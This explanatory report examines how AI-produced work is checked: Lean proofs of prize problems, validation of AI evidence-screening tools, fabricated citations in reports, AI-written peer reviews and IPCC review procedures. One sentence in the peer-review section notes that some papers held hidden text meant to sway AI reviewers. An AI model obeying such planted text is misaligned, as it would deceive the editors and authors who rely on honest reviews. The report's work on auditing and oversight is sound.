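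The proof assistant Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone sets out to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept a valid proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't show that there are infinitely many primes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

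One condition of the Navier–Stokes prize problem is that any outside force acting on the fluid must be smooth. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already produced singularities in related equations with rougher forces. If the formal statement had accidentally allowed a rough force, a proof could have passed Lean's check without solving the prize problem. Checking a statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires people who can read formal mathematics, as Lean's creator, de Moura, emphasises.

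Readers can learn very little from a correct proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the first AI-written proof from their project "the most horrendous I have ever read". Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly so they can use the idea elsewhere, and someone still has to extract that idea from the formal steps.

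Both teams relied heavily on the methods of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might also have benefited from unpublished work that he and Alpöge had done using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Lean can't settle this question of credit, because the answer is in OpenAI's records.

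The theorem also applies only to the equations, which treat a fluid as perfectly smooth at every scale. A real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so somebody has to measure one to find out how it behaves.

Most claims that matter for policy depend on facts about the world. No proof can show that a drug works or that a chemical is safe for infants, because that depends on what happens to people. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, concludes that AI can credibly work with less supervision where a computer can check results quickly than where the evidence comes from slow experiments. AI may therefore improve the reliability of mathematics and software much faster than that of medicine or social policy.

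### Auditing the AI system

Checking every output is often impractical. A team reviewing the evidence on a treatment may have 10,000 abstracts to sort, and if people recheck them all, AI saves no time. The team can instead audit the system by testing how well it sorts abstracts before relying on it.

The most developed guidance comes from RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three papers by more than 30 authors from organisations that produce evidence reviews. Four such organisations, including Cochrane, backed its aims in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). They hold reviewers responsible for the result even when AI did the work, and expect them to report any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement.

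Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish verification from validation. Verification means a person checks the output itself, which is feasible when AI has drafted a paragraph or a search query. Validation means testing the tool on cases with known answers, which RAISE expects when AI screens studies, extracts data or assesses their quality. The test cases must resemble the actual review and differ from those the team used to write its instructions to the AI.

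Suppose an AI rejects 9,700 of 10,000 abstracts, and a reviewer rereads 300 of the rejected ones and finds no relevant study. The reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected abstracts are relevant, but the AI could still have missed up to 97 studies. A better test would use studies that the team already knows are relevant. If the AI is tested on 60 such studies and keeps them all, it probably misses less than about 5% of relevant studies.

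After testing, the team decides whether to use the tool, use it with extra safeguards, or not use it. RAISE doesn't set a pass mark, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on how well a tool must perform. Leaving the pass mark open is reasonable for a general standard, because a missed study matters more in some reviews than in others. But a team under pressure could choose a pass mark that its favourite tool already meets.

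**Versions.** A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Kim and colleagues ran the same reference test on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026. The share of real references that it wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, although the model's name had not changed. They used the model through an intermediary, which may have caused the change. Either way, a department that had tested the service in May would have faced about twice as many false alarms in September as it expected. The two commercial tools in Litvak's test show no version number, so users can record only the date they ran them.

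To trace an error in a finished report written with AI, an auditor needs a log that includes the model's name and version, its instructions, the sources it retrieved, its answer and any later edits. Without this log, the auditor can't tell whether the model invented a finding or an official misread a correct answer. A department can keep these logs for its own use of AI, but only the developer has the records of how it trained the model.

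**Access.** Outsiders can test a commercial model by sending it questions, as Litvak did. They usually can't see whether its training data included those questions or what changed between versions, so much depends on what the developer chooses to reveal. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge access to its prompts. The prompts could show what the company asked its agents to do, but not what the model had learned earlier from other people's conversations.

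RAISE asks developers to publish how they built and tested their tools, where the data came from, and who has a financial interest. Review organisations can't force a company to comply, but they can refuse to use its product, as RAISE recommends when a tool is too opaque to assess. This could be effective for specialised review software, whose makers depend on such customers, but it gives reviewers little influence over a company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

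### Who audits, and with what interest

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and judged that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells the software it used for this audit, so it benefits when the software finds errors.

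That interest doesn't make the findings wrong. GPTZero published its verdict on every citation, so readers can check them. The Financial Times verified the findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The organisations named in the disputed case studies rejected KPMG's claims about them, and KPMG removed the report from several of its websites, according to The Decoder.

Of the 40 citations not rated accurate, GPTZero matched 28 to probable real sources, so the headline figure of five accurate out of 45 doesn't mean that KPMG cited 40 sources that don't exist. GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims, and combining the two sets of verdicts gives a more useful picture.

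| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong title or details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the badly written ones did. Checking only the reference details would have approved some citations that didn't fully support their claims and rejected some that did. Unsupported claims were also a more serious problem than errors in the reference details. One case study about AI agents cited a 2019 railway press release that didn't mention AI, and the "agents" in another source were people.

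A company that sells checking software has reasons to count minor faults as hallucinations and publicise embarrassing cases. A consulting firm auditing its own report has the opposite incentive, since each error it finds delays a payment or annoys a client. Academics may be more neutral, but some also build the tools they test. Kim and colleagues handled this well by leaving their own software out of the ranking. An auditor with a stake in the results can still be useful if it publishes its definitions and individual verdicts, and if someone without that stake checks a sample.

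### Building checks into government publishing

So far, outsiders have found most of the false references in government documents, usually after publication. Rachel George, a lecturer in international relations at Stanford, argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that governments should routinely check citations before they publish, much as they audit their accounts before publishing a budget. Academic publishers already screen manuscripts through shared systems, and George thinks governments could require similar screening for the research they commission.

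George also wants AI research tools to draw their claims from sources readers can open, and to tell the user when they can't find one. Common standards would encourage authors to disclose how they used AI. Governments would hire and train people to check sources, because software makes mistakes and a false accusation can damage someone's reputation.

The case for auditing is strongest for documents the public never sees. Journalists could look up the references in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, but nobody outside government can do that for a secret assessment of a military threat, so the government's own auditors may be the only people able to find an error. Officials might act on a fabricated claim within hours, and no court could reverse the decision.

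George doesn't estimate the cost, but the "Make America Healthy Again" report allows a rough calculation. At least nine of its 522 references didn't exist. A checker as good as the best one in *HALLMARK* would flag those nine and about 19 real references. If a person needs ten minutes for each flag and costs $80 an hour, reviewing the flags would cost about $370. With a tool that wrongly flags half of the real references, as RefChecker did in the GESIS test, it would cost about $3,600.

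Checking whether sources support the claims costs more. If the report makes 100 claims that matter for policy, and a specialist needs half an hour to compare each with its source, the work takes 50 hours and costs $4,000. The whole audit would then cost roughly $4,400 to $7,600, around 1% or less of what Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte for its healthcare report. The times and wages are guesses, and re-running a complicated analysis could add several days of work. But the total would have to be many times higher to justify skipping the audit of a major report.

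Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money, particularly when a minister wants the report next week. A department could reduce the delay by having authors record the supporting passage for each important claim as they write. As with financial audits, the auditors should probably not answer to the officials whose report they are checking, since those officials have the most to gain from a quick approval. If a government can't fully audit every document, it should run the software on all of them and have people read the sources behind the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

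## Independent review when papers multiply and reviewers use AI

An audit can find a missing reference or a number that the data don't support, but somebody still has to judge whether a study answers its question and whether its conclusions follow. In an independent review, the reviewers are competent, had no part in the work and have no stake in the result. Their blind spots should also differ from the author's, or they will approve the author's errors.

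Few reviews are fully independent. Many computer science conferences require authors to review other submissions, so reviewers may be judging papers that compete with their own. In a small field, the only competent reviewers may be the author's friends and rivals. If the reviewer and the author both rely on chatbots, the review may repeat the paper's mistakes, since models' errors are correlated.

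### How much review catches

Peer reviewers missed many errors long before chatbots existed. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ. The reviewers found an average of about 2.6 of the nine in the first paper. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again.

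Zhao and colleagues, who audited 111 million references, also measured how many fabricated ones get past two kinds of check. The first is moderation at arXiv, where volunteers and software screen each preprint before it appears. The researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, estimated the number of fabricated references in them, and compared it with the number in accepted manuscripts:

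share that passes = F(accepted) / (F(accepted) + F(rejected)) = 78.8%

where F is the estimated number of fabricated references in each group.

By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. If that ratio held throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Moderation therefore filters out fabricated references much better than random rejection would, even though arXiv doesn't ask its moderators to check reference lists. Papers with careless references seem to have other faults that moderators notice.

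The second check is journal review. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and looked for the same references in the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still present. This figure understates the effect of journal review because it excludes preprints that every journal rejected. It may also overstate the effect, since authors could have removed some fabricated references for reasons unrelated to review.

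A journal's impact is only a limited guide to whether its references are real. Journals in the top tenth for impact had markedly fewer fabricated references and those in the bottom tenth markedly more, but there was no clear trend in between. Reviewers usually read a paper for its argument and assume that the references are real. Software can check that the references exist, which would leave reviewers more time for errors that take expertise to find.

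### More papers, and reviews written by AI

Reviewers also have many more papers to read. The leading AI conferences have grown especially fast.

| Conference | Submissions the year before | Latest submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 38% |
| ICLR 2026 | About 11,600 | About 19,500 | 68% |
| AAAI 2026 | About 13,000 | Almost 29,000 | More than double |

These conferences are unusual because their field was growing quickly anyway and their authors adopted AI early. Each submission normally needs three or four reviews, and the organisers have addressed the shortage of reviewers partly by recruiting less experienced ones.

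In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, had analyzed roughly 75,800 peer reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference. Pangram judged that 21% were entirely AI-generated and that more than half showed some sign of AI use. If the entirely AI-generated reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of receiving at least one and a 20% chance of receiving two or more. An editor who saw two such reviews agree might treat them as independent opinions, although together they would be worth little more than one review.

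AI-assisted reviews may also be more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and found that those written with AI help tended to give higher scores. For papers near the acceptance threshold, receiving an AI-assisted review was associated with an increase of 4.9 percentage points in the chance of acceptance. Some papers have contained hidden text meant to influence AI reviewers.

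Conference organisers have responded with different rules. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for what they submitted. ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, had two policies: some reviewers agreed not to use language models at all, while others could use them to understand a paper or polish their writing. The organisers had marked the papers so that they could recognise many reviews produced by giving the file to a chatbot. They caught 506 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. Rejecting papers is a much stronger deterrent than a disclosure rule nobody checks, but it also punished co-authors who may not have known about the violation.

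Other rules limit the number of submissions. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if they have already passed peer review elsewhere. The US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, now limits each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in one round. A limit is easy to enforce and saves reviewers' time, but it also restricts careful authors.

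### Trials of AI-assisted review

Using AI to help reviewers rather than replace them has shown some promise. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest randomised trial, held at ICLR 2025. The system suggested improvements to draft reviews where a comment was vague, unprofessional or seemed to misunderstand the paper. Automated tests filtered out poor suggestions, and the system then sent optional feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews.

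Of the reviewers who received AI feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Reviewers selected for feedback also had longer discussions with authors afterwards than those who weren't. This last comparison is the strongest because it includes reviewers who ignored the feedback, while those who chose to revise may have been more conscientious to begin with. The trial showed that AI can make reviews clearer, but it didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors. Reviewers also kept much of their independence because they formed their own opinions before seeing any suggestions.

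AAAI 2026 gave every paper in full review an additional review that was openly written by AI. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several qualities, including technical accuracy. The AI gave no scores, and people still made the decisions. However, the study had no comparison group of papers without an AI review, and survey preferences are weaker evidence of a review's quality than whether it finds known errors.

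AI reviewers can find errors that an AI author missed. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a system called OSVERIFY examined 11 OpenAI preprints and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Each preprint was presented as solving a central problem in some area of mathematics. A mistake in a written proof doesn't make the theorem false, and mathematicians can often repair the argument. But the result suggests that an AI reviewer can save an expert time by listing suspicious steps before the expert starts reading. Litvak's test with planted errors also suggests this, although a person still had to sort a few real problems from dozens of comments.

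### Five physicists and a million lines of code

In autumn 2026 five physicists carried out one of the most demanding expert reviews of an AI result so far. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe forces between subatomic particles, and its predictions closely match experiments, but nobody had shown that its equations make complete mathematical sense in four dimensions. Showing this is the first part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The second part, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"), remains open.

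According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), OpenAI asked Nobel laureate David Gross to form an independent group of experts. Gross recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. They received a 1,147-page proof and a version in Lean.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that their committee compared the definitions and theorem in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee started with this comparison, which a program can't make. The members declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code ran to about a million lines. The members said they "do not claim to fully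 understand" the 1,147 pages in ordinary language.

They found two problems that Lean could not have caught. Douglas and colleagues described both in a statement on 25 November. OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The submission also failed to properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Mint notes that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s.

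The committee had no part in producing the proof, but OpenAI chose its chair. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that members of OpenAI's expert groups get the academic credit for the explanations they write. A reviewer who may later publish the standard explanation of a result has some reason to want the result to be right. The committee published two faults, which suggests that this conflict of interest did not determine its verdict.

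The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies on releasing results, kept a greater distance. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external board, but they set up their own group instead. AGMAI says its members accept no payment for the work. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) adds that they have signed nothing limiting what they say publicly, apart from confidentiality requirements. Still, complete independence is hard to find when the same few people set a problem, advise the company and judge the answer. Edward Witten, one of the nine, wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem with Jaffe.

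Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the proof did not answer the prize question. A proof can show that a series of ever finer approximations must have a limit without establishing much about that limit. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official problem statement excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. He argues that OpenAI has proved only the weak kind.

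Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the theorem follows and disagree about whether it is the one the prize requires. Jaffe is well placed to judge because he and Witten wrote the problem statement, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, and Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone". Still, the committee's stronger tests were designed to show that the theory is Yang–Mills theory, which may be a lower standard than the prize requires.

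**Should reviewers keep a result secret?** The committee held back the full proof until 25 November, a month after OpenAI's announcement. It compared the delay to arXiv's practice of holding papers for a few days while moderators look at them. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that a month of secrecy left outsiders no way to challenge OpenAI's claims. A reader commenting below the post adds that arXiv doesn't advertise a paper's conclusions while withholding the paper. The critics have the stronger argument. A short delay does little harm if the announcement waits too, but OpenAI's claims were already circulating. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* records that AGMAI had also called for immediate release. The committee later released everything, marked the parts that hadn't been reviewed, and said that the physics community should decide on any future policy of delay.

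### What a review like this costs

Neither OpenAI nor the committee seems to have published what the review cost. The verdict came 12 working days after the announcement. If each of the five experts spent half of that time on the review, it took 30 days of expert work. At $1,000 a day, that would be roughly $30,000, which is trivial for a Millennium Prize problem, though the experts' time is much scarcer than the money.

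Earlier that autumn OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts at once, covering 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Spending thirty days on each group would take more than 11,000 days, or about 50 years of full-time work, by people who nearly all have other work to do. Spending the same time on every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take almost 3,000 years. The Yang–Mills committee has invited other submissions on the same subject and already warns that it can't promise to review each one.

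A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how reviews can take less work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean written with the AI model Claude. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed it the next day. Dozens of people had recompiled the files, and separately written checking programs had accepted the proof.

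The Riemann proof was far longer than the Yang–Mills one, but the hardest part of the review was already done. The library contained an agreed formal statement of the hypothesis, so reviewers only had to confirm that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. For Yang–Mills theory, the committee had to work out the right statement itself. If mathematicians wrote and agreed on formal versions of important open problems in advance, they could accept many more results without convening a committee for each.

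Reviewers would still need to compare the formal proof with the paper. In October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. But a mathematician who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true would be studying an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

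AGMAI wants the companies to bear more of these costs. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, makes separate recommendations for results that nobody yet understands. A company releasing such a result should search the literature, credit earlier ideas, produce a readable version, and formalise the proof where possible. It should publish the prompts and the estimated computing cost. When it releases many results together, it should also state how many problems of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. It should help pay for people to work on understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions that decide where the money goes.

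Much of this would help outside mathematics too. A company can generate another paper with little effort, while reviewers do most of the work of checking it, so companies and authors have little reason to produce fewer. A journal could require authors to record the source passage behind each important claim before it sends their paper to reviewers. Funding reviewers through a separate body also keeps them from depending on the company whose work they judge.

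### Reviewing evidence for policy

Policy reports seldom contain formal statements that a program can check, so governments depend on people and procedures to check them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has the most elaborate procedure. Its reports pass through three groups with different interests.

Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected scientific leadership selects the authors, who assess published research rather than conducting new studies and state how confident they are in each main finding. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 works.

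Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second. Authors must respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the substantial ones. The 2021 report drew 78,007 comments, about 333 for each author, and the panel published them with the replies.

Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with authors present to make sure that the wording still fits the full report. Governments have a stake in the result, so this stage isn't independent review. In 2014, for example, delegates removed from one summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although they remained in the full report. Approval does add commitment, because a government can't easily dismiss findings that its own delegates accepted.

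Even this process can fail. The panel's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific source and had reached the report through a campaign group's publication. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but nobody made the authors act on the comments. A 2010 inquiry by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, found that the authors had not properly considered some of them. AI now produces similar errors.

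One argument for using AI in scientific assessments is the volume of research. In *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies* (2021), Max Callaghan and colleagues used a language model to sort abstracts and identified over 100,000 studies that might document climate impacts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2022 report on impacts cited about 34,000 works across all its subjects. A team of volunteers can't read everything relevant, and what they already know will influence what they leave out. *Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments* (Veruska Muccione and colleagues, 2024) argues for combining such tools with experts' judgement.

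The objections differ by stage. A search tool could favour research in English or by prominent authors, although the panel could measure this by testing the tool on studies already known to be relevant. Letting a model draft the findings is riskier. Authors have to defend each sentence of the summary to delegates, some of whom want to weaken it. An author who only approved a model's wording may not be able to explain why a finding deserves "high confidence" instead of "medium".

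AI could also overwhelm the review stage. If each comment took ten minutes to answer, the 78,007 comments on the 2021 report would have needed about 13,000 hours. A lobby group with a chatbot could now send thousands of plausible objections in an afternoon, and under the current rules the authors would have to answer them all. The panel might need AI to group similar comments. This would mostly save clerical work, provided that a review editor read a sample of the originals and the authors still saw any comment that didn't fit a group.

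Most government reports will never be reviewed this thoroughly, and a court usually reviews a policy only after someone has been harmed. But a department could copy the parts that cost least. It could send a draft to two outside experts, ask them to write down their own view of the main evidence before reading the draft's conclusions or any AI summary, and publish their comments with its replies. It could also let someone other than the author delay publication until the replies are adequate. That power might have stopped the glacier claim.
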